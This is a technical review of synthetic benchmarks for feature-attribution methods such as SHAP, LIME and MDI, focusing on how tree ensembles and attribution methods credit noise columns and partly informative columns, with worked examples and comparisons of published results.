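The simplest kind of benchmark generates data from a known formula, trains a model on them and lowers a method's score for crediting columns that are not in the formula. *ChaosMining* (2024) did this with 100 noise columns and neural networks that predict a number. The plain gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each input, had the best top-*k* precision. All the methods scored better when the network predicted better, which suggests the score partly measured the network.

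*AGOP-IxG* (May 2026) uses three tasks, each with 20 columns and three classes. In the linear task, the class depends on which of three weighted sums of the first five columns is largest. The sparse task replaces these sums with squares, products and waves of the same five columns, and the interaction task uses products of pairs among six columns. The remaining columns are pure noise, 15 in the first two tasks and 14 in the interaction task. The main score, noise feature mass, is the average share of credit given to all the noise columns combined.

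| Method | Linear: noise share | Linear: top-5 precision | Sparse: noise share | Interaction: noise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 6.6% | 0.895 | 24.4% | 40.2% |
| SHAP | 16.0% | 0.801 | 40.9% | 49.6% |
| LIME | 17.2% | 0.915 | 61.9% | 62.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 24.5% | 0.685 | 45.3% | 52.6% |
| Input times gradient | 29.9% | 0.643 | 46.1% | 53.6% |
| Even split or random ranking | 75% | 0.25 | 75% | 70% |

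LIME has the best top-5 precision on the linear task but gives noise 2.6 times as much credit as AGOP-IxG, the paper's own method. The two scores therefore rank the methods differently in real results, as they did in the invented example.

The high noise shares on the other two tasks may be partly correct. The networks classified every training row correctly but only about 85% of test rows. Katakam, the paper's author, puts the gap down to random noise in the labels. But a network that fits every noisy label has memorised some of them, and 15 irrelevant columns would help it tell those rows apart. Katakam excludes rows that the network gets wrong because credit for noise may be accurate there, but it could also be accurate on rows the network gets right. Shuffling the noise columns and measuring how much the network's outputs change would have shown how much it relied on them, but Katakam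 reports no such check.

The score also favours AGOP-IxG because of how the method works. It multiplies each row's gradient by a matrix of the directions in which the gradient is usually strong, and drops the weakest directions. On the linear task it kept 2 of 20 directions. It therefore gives noise columns little credit even when the network relies on them slightly. On two real datasets, where the test was to remove the top-ranked columns and retrain, it ranked last of five methods on one and third on the other, though all five had similar results.

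The paper's rank correlations with the true attributions are also hard to interpret. On the linear task, the 15 noise columns all have a true credit of zero, so they tie. A method that ranks the five informative columns perfectly but gives the noise columns tiny, unequal credits can reach a Spearman correlation of only 0.76. AGOP-IxG's 0.71 and SHAP's 0.64 should therefore be compared with 0.76 rather than 1. In the sparse task, each class depends on only two or three columns. If the true attribution covers only the predicted class, as it does in the linear task, the corresponding maximum is between 0.52 and 0.62. The two best methods scored 0.52 and 0.51.

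### The same approach with trees

All these results come from neural networks. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) used decision trees and random forests of depth 2. They generated 24 datasets, each with 1,000 rows and two columns, x₁ and x₂. In half of the datasets the target was the negation of x₁, so x₂ was irrelevant, and in the other half it was the exclusive-or of both columns. They varied the correlation between the columns from 0 to 1 and flipped none, 25% or 50% of the labels.

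The models' built-in importance scores already show how much the choice of model matters. These are the shares of x₂ when it is independent of x₁ and the target depends only on x₁:

| Labels flipped | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.16 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.61 | 0.45 |

With clean labels, both models were perfectly accurate, but the noise column received credit only in the forest. This is probably because the forest chooses columns at random at each split, which forces some trees to start with x₂. In the last row, the labels are random and neither column predicts anything, so the large shares for x₂ are its part of the credit for a useless model, not a mistake.

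Ayad and colleagues then compared six attribution methods on the decision trees. LIME and a similar method that fits local linear models gave too much credit to irrelevant columns, and the researchers advise against using either when a table may contain such columns. Tree Interpreter, which adds up the changes in a tree's prediction along the row's path, was the most sensitive to label noise. Three versions of SHAP, including TreeSHAP, gave very similar results.

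The advice about LIME is plausible, because on the clean data the tree never used x₂ and any credit for it was an error. The comparisons with the "true" importance are less reliable. When some labels are flipped, the formula multiplies the true importance by the fraction flipped, so x₁ has a true importance of 0.25 with 25% flipped and 0.5 with 50% flipped. With 50% flipped, it should be zero. The formula also gives x₂ an importance equal to its correlation with x₁, even if the tree never splits on x₂. A method that correctly gives x₂ no credit when the tree ignores it therefore scores lower, which may be why the SHAP methods agreed least with the "true" importance.

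### Taking the truth from the model

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) avoids this problem by defining the ground truth as what the trained model does. It restricts each column of a table to 101 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. A column's true importance for a given row is the change in the model's output when that column's value moves down one step. The altered row is still valid, and the ground truth holds even if the model has learned the wrong pattern.

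All three columns in their table are informative, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so it doesn't test whether a method credits noise. The score is the overlap between the true and estimated credit, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Overlap with the truth |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.98 |
| LORE (based on a local decision tree) | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.60 |
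| LIME | 0.56 |

The gradient was almost certain to rank first, because the true values were changes in output over a step of 0.01, and for a smooth model that change is almost exactly the gradient times 0.01. SHAP and integrated gradients compared each row with a row of zeros, so they measured something different. The ranking shows which methods describe the effect of a small change, and a low score doesn't mean that a method misdescribes the model.

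One could add a noise column to this framework, and a method would then lose marks only for credit that the model's behaviour doesn't justify. For tree ensembles, though, the step would have to be larger than 0.01. A step that small often crosses no threshold in any tree, so the true importance of every column would be zero on many rows.

### Writing the model by hand

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) go further in *XAI-Units* and set the network's weights by hand, as Zhang and colleagues had recommended for images. Each small network has one known behaviour, such as a weighted sum or a logical AND, and comes with matching data. They compare this approach with unit testing in software, where a programmer checks one function at a time.

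One of these networks computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Some of its inputs add the same amount to every class's score, so they cancel out and do not affect the probabilities. Lee and colleagues measured how much credit each of seven methods gave these irrelevant inputs for the probabilities, averaged over five trials. Six methods had an error of 0.000, and the seventh, DeepLIFT, had an error of 62.9.

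DeepLIFT traces the difference between an input and a reference back through the network's layers, and nothing in its design explains such a result. Lee and colleagues found the cause in Captum, a popular software library, which applied a normalisation step to the probabilities when the original method applies it to the class scores. Applying the step to the class scores reduced the error to 0.000.

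They also trained ordinary networks on the same data. On these, the faulty version of DeepLIFT had an error of only 0.002, in line with the other methods, so testing only trained networks would have missed the fault. The other methods' errors rose slightly, to between 0.001 and 0.007. These small errors could come from the methods or from the networks, which were 94% accurate and may have used the irrelevant inputs a little. On the AND task, integrated gradients matched the truth exactly for the hand-written network but had an error of 0.044 for the trained one. Lee and colleagues expected such gaps, since a trained network may not follow the rule that generated its data.

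Even in a hand-written model, there is more than one way to divide credit between inputs that work together. Lee and colleagues mostly define the true credit by setting inputs to zero. When one input changes the weight of another, Shapley values split the credit between them. In that case, an estimate of Shapley values had an error of 0.073, while integrated gradients had none. That error reflects the definition of true credit at least as much as the method. An input that never affects the output is a safer test, because every method that aims to describe the model should give it zero credit.

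### Choosing between the two

When a benchmark generates data from a formula and trains a model on it, the model learns from finite, noisy samples and sometimes picks up noise, as real models do. That realism matters most in practice, but it means that credit that looks wrong could be the attribution method's error or an accurate reflection of a bad model. A hand-written model removes that doubt, but it can't show how often training leads a model to use noise. Lee and colleagues concede that results on hand-written models may not carry over to real ones.

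Both are easy to do for tree ensembles. An experimenter can write a few trees that split only on the coordinates and run the attribution software on the widened two-moons table. Both versions of TreeSHAP should then give the third column exactly zero on every row, and a nonzero value indicates a software fault or a wrong setting. The same software can then explain the trained ensemble. If the third column gets 2% of the credit, the experimenter can compare that with how much the model's outputs change when the column's values change.

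## When the feature is pure noise

A trained tree ensemble usually splits on a noise column somewhere, so a method that describes the model accurately will give the column some credit. How often the trees use the column depends largely on the number of places where they can split it and the minimum number of rows allowed in a leaf.

### How a noise column wins splits

At each node, the training algorithm keeps the best available split without checking whether it is better than chance would produce. A noise column with two values has one possible threshold and a noise column with 20 values has 19, so the second has many more chances to look useful.

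A single threshold on a noise column has a 5% chance of separating the labels well enough to pass a significance test at the 5% level. If the thresholds were independent, the probability that at least one of *k* passed would be 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

| Distinct values in the noise column | Thresholds | Chance of at least one lucky hit, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 9 | 37% |
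| 20 | 19 | 62% |

Real thresholds are far from independent, so these figures overstate the effect. With 120 rows and 20 equally common values, raising the threshold by one value moves only about six rows to the other side. In the middle of such a column, the results of neighbouring thresholds have a correlation of about 0.9. The true chance for 20 values is therefore between 5% and 62%. But software that treats the 20 values as unordered categories can divide them into two groups in 524,287 ways, which makes it more likely that some split will look useful by chance.

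Statisticians have known about this selection bias for decades. *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection* (2021) traces it to the exhaustive search in CART, the standard algorithm for growing trees, and notes that random forests and boosted trees can inherit it. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) point out in *The revival of the Gini importance?* that MDI has the same bias, and they propose a fast correction.

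In the two-moons test, the noise column has no such advantage, because all three columns are continuous and have about the same number of thresholds. Where the moons overlap and no column predicts the label, each column has roughly a one-in-three chance of giving the best split. The bias matters when someone adds a continuous noise column to a table of yes-or-no columns, which is easy to do with medical or lending data.

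### Deep trees and small leaves

A noise feature is also more likely to produce a good split by chance in a small node. If a node holds two rows of each class, a continuous noise column puts the four rows in random order, and a single threshold separates the classes perfectly in a third of the possible orders. With four rows of each class the chance is 3%, and with 50 of each it is practically zero. A tree that keeps splitting until every leaf is pure makes many of its splits in small nodes.

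Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, turned this into a bound. Let *G*₀(*T*) be the total MDI that a tree *T* gives to all the noise columns together. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sup_{T} G_0(T)\Bigr] \;\le\; C\,\frac{d\,\log(np)}{m}$$

Here *n* is the number of rows, *p* the number of columns, *d* the maximum depth, *m* the minimum number of rows in a leaf and *C* a constant. The supremum means the bound covers the worst tree within these depth and leaf-size limits, however the algorithm found it. The proof assumes that the noise columns are independent of one another and of the relevant columns.

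The argument behind the formula has three steps:

1. Each node is a box in the space of columns, and at most *d* splits define it. Up to boxes that contain the same rows, there are at most about (*np*)ᵈ of them.
2. In a box with *N* rows, a large chance reduction in impurity is exponentially unlikely. Even the luckiest of (*np*)ᵈ boxes therefore gains only about *d* log(*np*)/*N*.
3. MDI weights each split by the node's share of the rows, *N*/*n*, so a lucky split contributes about *d* log(*np*)/*n* whatever the size of its node. A tree whose leaves hold at least *m* rows has at most *n*/*m* splits, and multiplying the two gives the bound.

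Halving the minimum leaf size therefore doubles the bound, while doubling the number of columns hardly changes it. Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound that falls as 1/*m* when no column is relevant, so the dependence on leaf size is not an artifact of the upper bound. If every column has a limited number of categories, log(*np*) shrinks to log *p*, which fits the advantage of columns with many values.

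The bound is useful for estimating how the credit scales, but not how large it is. The constant in the proof is at least 512. With 14,000 rows, three columns, depth 6 and leaves of at least 100 rows, the right-hand side is about 330 times the target's noise variance, although MDI can never exceed the target's total variance. Li and colleagues suggest leaves larger than the square root of *n*, which is about 118 rows here, but that is a rule of thumb.

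Their simulation shows the predicted pattern. They grew forests of 300 trees on 200 rows with one relevant column and four noise columns. The MDI of the noise columns fell significantly as the minimum leaf size rose from 1 to 50, and rose as the maximum tree depth increased from 1 to 20. The effect also appears outside simulations. Hattrick-Simpers, DeCost and colleagues trained random forests to recognise high-entropy alloys, a class of metals. When tree depth was unlimited, as is usually advised, the forests often ranked a randomly generated column among the most important.

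Boosted trees have some protection against noise because they are usually shallow and penalise extreme leaf values. Sun explains in *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees* that XGBoost's default penalty adds 1 to the denominator of each leaf's average when the model minimises squared error. A leaf with one row keeps half its value, while a leaf with 100 rows keeps 99%. The trees can still make chance splits into tiny leaves, but those splits have less effect on predictions.

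### Five columns, of which at most one matters

The usual simulation of this bias comes from *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007). It has 120 rows, five predictors and a two-class target. X1 is continuous, and X2 to X5 have 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the null case, all five are independent of the target, so a fair score should not tend to rank any of them above the others. In the power case, only X2 affects the target. The target is 1 with probability 0.5 − *r* in one category of X2 and 0.5 + *r* in the other.

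Loecher used this design to compare MDI with SHAP. He set *r* to 0.15 in the power case and repeated each case 100 times with forests of 400 trees. In the null case, MDI strongly favoured the continuous column and the columns with many categories, and SHAP favoured them less strongly. In the power case, both methods gave the four noise columns too much credit.

MDI did especially badly. In an earlier run of the same power case, *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (Loecher, 2020) found that X2, the only relevant column, had the lowest average MDI of the five. With about 60 rows in each category and rates of 35% and 65%, the difference is more than three standard errors, so tabulating the target against X2 would probably have revealed it.

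Permutation importance can be right on average and still rank a noise column first in the one run an analyst sees. When Strobl and colleagues ran the null case 1,000 times, the average score was close to zero for every column, but the scores for X5, the column with 20 categories, varied most from run to run.

SHAP is less biased than MDI because its credits can be positive or negative. Loecher points out that chance splits in different trees often push a row's prediction in opposite directions. These pushes partly cancel when SHAP averages them, whereas MDI sums impurity reductions, which are never negative.

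The cancellation is incomplete for the forest's training rows. In a fully grown tree, each training row ends up in a leaf that predicts the row's own label. If half of the labels are positive, the credits for a positive row sum to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in every tree trained on it. About 63% of the trees are trained on a given row. In the null case, the other trees predict its label no better than chance, so their credits sum to about zero on average. The forest's credits for a positive training row therefore sum to about 0.63 × 0.5 = 0.32, even though no feature is related to the label. The columns with the most thresholds get most of this credit, because the trees split on them most often.

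### Comparing rows the model saw with rows it did not

This suggests computing importance on out-of-bag rows, but the result depends on how one uses them. Suppose a node holds ten training rows, five of them positive. A chance split on a noise column sends six rows left, four of them positive, and four rows right, one of them positive. The average label is 0.67 on the left and 0.25 on the right, so the split adds 0.17 to the prediction for a row that goes left and subtracts 0.25 from the prediction for a row that goes right.

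Li and colleagues proved that a column's MDI in a tree is the average, over the training rows, of these changes multiplied by the row's label. Here that is (4 × 0.17 − 1 × 0.25)/10 = 0.042, which is how much the split reduces the variance of the labels. On new rows, half the labels on each side of the split are positive, so the same average is zero. Li and colleagues therefore compute the average on the out-of-bag rows and call the result MDI-oob.

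Two simpler ideas don't work as well. Recomputing the *impurity reduction* on out-of-bag rows helps little, because it is never negative on any rows. Averaging the *absolute* changes over new rows doesn't remove the credit either. In the example, this average is 0.2 for both training and new rows. Absolute SHAP values have the same weakness, although averaging over many trees reduces it.

Loecher's correction for SHAP compares two credits for the same row, one from a forest that trained on the row and one from a forest that didn't:

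1. Split the data into two halves, A and B, and train a separate forest on each.
2. Compute SHAP values for the rows of B with both forests. Those from forest B are in-sample, and those from forest A are out-of-sample.
3. For each column, fit a straight line that predicts the out-of-sample values from the in-sample ones, and record its slope.
4. Multiply the column's in-sample values by that slope.

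If a column is relevant, both forests learn roughly the same pattern and the slope is well above zero. If it is noise, each forest fits chance patterns in its own half of the data, so the slope is close to zero and the column's credit shrinks to almost nothing. The data need not be split evenly. A single forest also works if one computes SHAP values tree by tree and separates the rows each tree was trained on from its out-of-bag rows. Loecher found that this version, which takes less computation, had a similar effect.

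In a power case with 240 rows and *r* = 0.25, the in-sample values explained 91% of the variance of the out-of-sample values for X2, and no more than 5% for any other column. Loecher also trained a forest on the Titanic data with the passenger's ID number as one of four columns. For passenger 42, ordinary SHAP ranked the ID as the second-largest influence on the predicted chance of survival and ticket class as a distant fourth. The correction reduced the ID's credit to almost nothing. Randomly reordering the ID barely changed the spread of its SHAP values, as one would expect of noise, although nobody can prove that the ID is uninformative.

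The corrected credits describe the data better but the model worse, so they are an improvement only if the credits are meant to describe the data. They also no longer sum to the prediction. Loecher offers an optional step that restores the sum by multiplying all of a row's credits by a common factor. Suppose sex gets 0.30 and the ID gets 0.20, with slopes of 0.9 and 0.05. Shrinking gives 0.27 and 0.01, and rescaling to the original total of 0.50 gives 0.48 and 0.02. Sex now has 60% more credit than before, though the model hasn't changed. In the null case, rescaling can undo the whole correction. If every slope is 0.02, the common factor is 50 and each column gets its original credit back. Experimenters who want to measure the share of credit given to noise should leave this step out.

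### Ranking 50 columns

Five columns are too few for a good test of ranking, so Li and colleagues designed a larger one. It has 50 independent columns, and column *j* takes the values 0 to *j*, so the first has two values and the last has 51. Five of the first ten columns, chosen at random, are relevant, and the other 45 are noise. With *S* as the set of relevant columns, the target is 1 with probability

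$$P(Y=1\mid X)=\mathrm{Logistic}\Bigl(\tfrac{2}{5}\sum_{j\in S}\tfrac{X_j}{j}-1\Bigr)$$

The score is again the AUC for attributions. The signal is very weak. Moving one relevant column from its lowest value to its highest raises the probability from about 45% to 55% when the others are average. Even a perfect model would classify only about 56% of rows correctly.

Loecher repeated the test 100 times with fully grown trees. The table shows his results beside those of Li and colleagues, who averaged the results of 40 repeats for each of two leaf sizes.

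| Score | Li and colleagues, leaves of 1 or more | Li and colleagues, leaves of 100 or more | Loecher, leaves of 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDI | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| MDI-oob | 0.76 | 0.75 | – |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| SHAP | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Out-of-bag SHAP | – | – | 0.73 |
| Shrunk SHAP | – | – | 0.89 |

An AUC of 0.10 is far worse than the 0.5 expected from random scores. A score can fall this low only if it ranks columns by something negatively related to relevance, which here is the number of distinct values. Forty of the noise columns have more values than any relevant column. Ranking columns by this number alone would put those 40 above every relevant column and do no better than chance among the other ten. The resulting AUC would be 12.5/225, or 0.06, which is only slightly worse than MDI's.

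By the same arithmetic, a score that ranked the columns with the *fewest* values first, without looking at the target, would have an AUC of 0.94 and beat every method in the table. Li and colleagues put the relevant columns among the first ten to make the test as hard as possible for MDI, so a high AUC could come from recognising relevant columns or from a bias towards columns with few values. The 0.89 for shrunk SHAP is therefore impressive only if the correction has no such bias. Drawing the relevant columns from all 50 would remove this ambiguity.

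Permutation importance did poorly for another reason. Li and colleagues note that their forests had quite low accuracy on new data, so shuffling a relevant column reduced it only slightly more than shuffling a noise column did.

### A second team gets a different order

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, used the same procedure to test their own correction. The correction measures how far a SHAP value could move if the leaves contained a few more training rows with unknown labels. A leaf with 2 rows, both positive, predicts 1. With 2 more rows of unknown label, its prediction could range from 0.5 to 1. A leaf with 200 rows, 120 positive, would stay between 0.594 and 0.604.

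If the tree's splits stay fixed, each SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf values, so its range is easy to compute. Zhu and colleagues place the extra rows, usually two per tree, in the leaves where they would change the column's credit most. They then take the smallest absolute value in the range and average it over the test rows. A column loses more of its credit when that credit comes from leaves with few rows.

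The method needs no second forest, but it doesn't test whether a pattern holds in new data. It measures fragility fairly well, but fragility is only a clue that a column is noise. On four real datasets, the researchers retrained each forest 100 times on resampled rows and recorded how much each SHAP value varied. The rank correlation between this variation and the width of the method's ranges was 0.80 to 0.92 for forests, though only 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees.

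On the 50-column test, their score had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.85 for out-of-bag SHAP, 0.82 for ordinary SHAP and 0.79 for shrunk SHAP. Shrunk SHAP, Loecher's best method, came last, and ordinary SHAP did much better than it had in his test. Several differences between the experiments could explain why the results differ.

Loecher allowed leaves with a single row. For their real datasets, Zhu and colleagues chose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 rows by cross-validation, but they don't say whether they did the same here. If they did, their forests had less overfitting to correct. Li and colleagues found that raising the minimum from 1 to 100 increased SHAP's score from 0.55 to 0.68. Larger leaves could explain why ordinary SHAP improved and why the corrections gained less, but they don't readily explain why shrinking made the ranking worse than no correction. However, the slopes of the relevant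 columns are hard to estimate when the signal is this weak, and a slope that is too low by chance pushes a relevant column down the ranking.

Zhu and colleagues averaged SHAP over test rows, while Loecher's ordinary SHAP values mixed in-bag and out-of-bag credit. Loecher's 2020 paper reported an AUC of 0.56 for in-bag credit alone, 0.66 for the mixture and 0.73 for out-of-bag credit alone. Zhu and colleagues' 0.82 should therefore be compared with a figure closer to 0.73 than to 0.66. Sun ran the same test on XGBoost and also found that held-out rows generally gave higher AUCs than training rows.

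Zhu and colleagues generated 2,000 rows. Loecher's 2023 paper also gives 2,000, but his 2020 paper reports the same AUCs for MDI, permutation importance, SHAP and out-of-bag SHAP with 1,000, so at least one of his descriptions must be wrong or incomplete. If he used 1,000, his forests had half as much data as Zhu and colleagues had to learn a weak signal.

**Columns per split.** Loecher's forests chose from 3 random columns at each split, and Li and colleagues' forests chose from 10. All the available columns are noise at 72% of splits with 3 columns and at 31% with 10. Zhu and colleagues don't give their setting. The setting may matter a good deal, since Loecher got 0.66 for ordinary SHAP and Li and colleagues got 0.55 with the same leaf size.

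Some of these differences could be chance, because Zhu and colleagues averaged only 5 repeats. Li and colleagues report a standard error of 0.023 for SHAP over 40 repeats with fully grown trees, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.15 between single runs and a standard error of about 0.065 for an average of 5. The drop in shrunk SHAP from 0.89 to 0.79 is about one and a half of these standard errors and could easily be chance. The rise in ordinary SHAP from 0.66 to 0.82 is about two and a half, so it probably has another cause. The methods presumably ran on the same five datasets, which makes the differences between methods more reliable than a standard error of 0.065 implies. But the gap of 0.01 between the interval score and ordinary SHAP is too small to interpret without an error estimate.

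Zhu and colleagues have not refuted Loecher's result, and nobody has really replicated it. A useful next experiment would be to run all of these scores on the same 100 datasets, with minimum leaf sizes of 1 and 10. If shrunk SHAP leads at 1 but not at 10, leaf size is the explanation.

### Is the model at fault or the attribution?

Suppose a noise column gets 5% of the credit in a two-moons test. To find out whether the model or the attribution method is responsible, the experimenter can change one and keep the other fixed.

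The first step is to keep the model fixed, replace the column's values on held-out rows as in the check before attribution, and record how far the outputs move. If the column's effect doesn't depend on the other columns and its interventional SHAP values are roughly normal, the average absolute change in output should be about 1.4 times the average absolute SHAP value. A noise column with an average absolute SHAP value of 0.05 in log-odds should therefore move the log-odds by about 0.07. If the outputs move by about that much, the attribution is accurate, and the column gets credit because the training algorithm made the model depend on it.

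If changing the noise column doesn't change the model's outputs at all, any credit it receives is an attribution error. *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection* (2021) warns that TreeSHAP can credit a column that has no influence on the prediction. For example, consider a small tree that splits first on the noise column z. Both branches then split on x at the same threshold and output 1 if x is low and 0 otherwise, so z doesn't affect the output. Suppose each branch received 50 training rows, and by chance x was low in 30 of the low-z rows but only 20 of the high-z rows. For a row with low z and low x, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives z a credit of 0.05 out of 0.50, because conditioning on low z raises the estimated output from 0.5 to 0.6. Interventional TreeSHAP, with the training rows as background, gives z exactly zero. Running both versions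 on the same model is therefore a quick way to find this error.

The next test keeps the attribution method and changes the model. Retraining with larger leaves should reduce the credit if it came from overfitting. Removing the selection bias is a more direct test. Strobl and colleagues identified two causes of this bias in random forests: searching for the best threshold, and drawing each tree's rows with replacement, which duplicates some rows and makes chance patterns look better supported. They used an R function, cforest, whose trees select columns without favouring those with many values. In the null case, the trees chose all five columns about equally often only when the researchers also drew the rows without replacement. If a noise column's credit falls to the level of the other noise columns in a forest built this way, its many thresholds were the cause.

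| Trees split on the noise column | Outputs move when its values change | Credit | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | above zero | attribution method or software |
| yes | no | above zero | attribution method |
| yes | yes | in proportion to the movement | model |
| yes | yes | zero | attribution method, as a description of the model |

The last row applies to corrected scores such as shrunk SHAP, which remove credit on purpose even when the model uses the column. Loecher's slopes are still useful for diagnosis. A slope near zero means two forests trained on different rows find unrelated effects for the column, as expected when they fit noise. A slope well above zero means both have learned the same pattern, so the experimenter should check whether the "noise" column leaks the target or acts as a suppressor.

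## When the feature is partly or fully informative

The ideal share of credit for a noise column is close to zero. A partly informative column has no such obvious target, and Merrill and colleagues expected only that it would get "some" credit. A small problem with an exact solution gives a more useful standard.

### A reference curve

An example table has one original column, x, one added column, z, and two equally common classes. Within each class, x and z are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The class means are −1 and 1 for x, and −*d*/2 and *d*/2 for z, where *d* is the distance between z's two means. When *d* = 0, z is pure noise, and as *d* grows, z gets closer to a copy of the target.

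Bayes' rule gives the best possible model. The evidence from z is the log of the ratio between its two bell curves, which is −(z − *d*/2)²/2 + (z + *d*/2)²/2 = *d*z. The same calculation for x gives 2x. Because the columns are independent within each class, the two pieces of evidence add up:

$$\text{log-odds} = 2x + d\,z$$

This model is linear, so the marginal Shapley value of each column is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, as in the loan example of Chen and colleagues. Both averages are zero here, so the credits are 2x and *d*z.

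The last step is to find the average absolute value of *d*z. Within a class, z is normal with a mean of *d*/2 or −*d*/2, so the average is

$$m(d) = d\left[\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-d^2/8} + \tfrac{d}{2}\bigl(2\Phi(\tfrac{d}{2}) - 1\bigr)\right]$$

With *d* = 1, the bracket is 0.704 + 0.191, so *m*(1) = 0.90. For x, the same formula gives *m*(2) = 2.33. The added column's share is 0.90/(0.90 + 2.33), or 28%.

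| *d* | AUC of z alone | Mean absolute credit of z | Share of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 28% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 2.33 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 4.68 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 8.07 | 78% |
| 8 | above 0.999 | 32.0 | 93% |

The share rises steadily toward 100% but never reaches it at any finite *d*. For large *d*, *m*(*d*) is close to *d*²/2, so a share of 99% requires a *d* of about 21.5. The original column, x, also gets more credit than its contribution to accuracy might suggest. With *d* = 4, x gets 22% of the credit, although adding it to z raises accuracy only from 97.7% to 98.7%.

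When the feature is an "equal mixture" of the label and standard normal noise, coding the labels as −1/1 instead of 0/1 doubles *d* from 1 to 2 and raises the correct share from 28% to 50%.

### Applying the curve to other data

The two moons are not Gaussian, but the calculation of z's credit still applies if the experimenter generates z from only the label and fresh Gaussian noise. The best model's log-odds are then some function of the coordinates plus *d*z, so the marginal credit of z is still *d*z, however complicated that function is. Replacing 2.33 with the total absolute credit of the coordinates in a model trained without z gives the expected share. If that total is 6, the shares for *d* = 1, 2 and 4 are 13%, 28% and 57%.

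The credit for a binary column that matches the label with probability *q* is always ±log(*q*/(1 − *q*)), or ±1.10 when *q* = 0.75. At that *q*, its share is 32% against an original column with *d* = 2. For an exact copy of the label, the logarithm is infinite. The log-odds are also infinite on any row where the uniform column from the construction step determines the label, so that column needs a reference curve in probabilities instead of log-odds.

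The curve is valid only for the marginal value function. Under the conditional version, knowing x reveals something about z, so x gets part of the credit for what z contributes. As *d* grows in the Gaussian problem, the conditional share of z levels off at about 68% instead of approaching 100%. Chen and colleagues observed the same sharing in a linear model with three Gaussian columns and weights of 1, 2 and 3. For a row with the value 1 in every column, the credits are 1, 2 and 3 when the columns are independent. If the second and third columns have a correlation of *ρ*, their conditional credits become 2 + *ρ*/2 and 3 − *ρ*/2, and both equal 2.5 when the two columns are identical.

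### Why trained trees leave the curve

A tree ensemble greedily chooses the best split at each node, which favours the stronger column, rather than weighing the columns by Bayes' rule. For example, suppose we boost trees that each have a single split at zero, using squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, on the Gaussian data with *d* = 1. The first nine trees all split on x, and only after that does splitting on z reduce the remaining errors more. If training stopped after nine trees, z would get none of the credit instead of 28%.

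Early stopping ends training when validation accuracy stops improving, so real models don't usually stop this soon. But early stopping, or any rule that rejects splits with a small gain, is still more likely to exclude a weak column that enters late. Deeper trees reduce the problem because they can split on z lower in the first tree.

When the added column z is highly informative, greedy splitting gives it too much credit. With *d* = 8, only about 1 row in 30,000 is on the wrong side of zero, so a single split on z often separates all 14,000 training rows perfectly. The trees then gain nothing by splitting on x, and z gets 100% of the credit instead of 93%. Trained trees should therefore follow a steeper curve than the reference, with too little credit for weak columns and too much for strong ones.

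*Understanding Random Forests* (2014), a thesis by Gilles Louppe, describes an extreme case in which one column determines the target and another is a slightly noisy copy of the first. If every split can use either column, the trees split on the first one at the root. This leaves nothing to explain, so the noisy copy gets zero MDI even though it is almost as informative. Louppe calls this masking. If each split can use only one randomly chosen column, the two columns get nearly equal MDI.

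Adding an irrelevant third column to Louppe's example reduces the masking. Suppose each split still uses the better of two randomly drawn columns. A third of the time, the root's two candidates are the noisy copy and the irrelevant column. The root then splits on the copy, so the copy's share rises from zero to about a third, although its relation to the target hasn't changed.

According to *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021), masking cannot hide a strongly relevant column, meaning one with information about the target that all the other columns together lack. In the partial condition, the added column is strongly relevant as long as the coordinates leave some doubt about the label, so its credit should be above zero with enough data and fully grown trees. In the full condition, the coordinates give no information about the label beyond what the copy gives, so the copy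 can mask them completely.

### A forest that sees one column at a time

Random column sampling works against masking, sometimes so strongly that a copy of the target cannot get all the credit. With three columns, scikit-learn's recommended setting for random forests leaves one random column at each split. Louppe derived the exact MDI for this case, assuming unlimited data, infinitely many trees, categorical columns, and trees that use each column once on every branch. For three columns, the formula for z is

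$$\text{MDI}(z) = \tfrac13 I(z;Y) + \tfrac16\bigl[I(z;Y\mid x_1) + I(z;Y\mid x_2)\bigr] + \tfrac13 I(z;Y\mid x_1,x_2)$$

Here *I*(z; *Y*) is the information that z carries about the label *Y*, and a vertical bar means that the columns after it are already known. The fractions are the probabilities that a tree splits on z first, after one particular coordinate, or last. They are also the weights in the Shapley formula, so in these forests MDI is a Shapley value whose payoff is information about the label.

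Suppose the label carries 1 bit, x₁ alone reveals 0.3 bit of it, x₂ alone 0.5 bit, and the two together 0.9 bit. A copy of the label adds whatever is still missing, which is 1 bit at the root, 0.7 bit after x₁, 0.5 bit after x₂ and 0.1 bit after both. Its MDI is

$$\tfrac13(1) + \tfrac16(0.7 + 0.5) + \tfrac13(0.1) = 0.57$$

The total is 1 bit, so the copy gets 57% of the credit, x₁ gets 17% and x₂ gets 27%. If the coordinates together determine the label, the copy's share is always between one third and two thirds.

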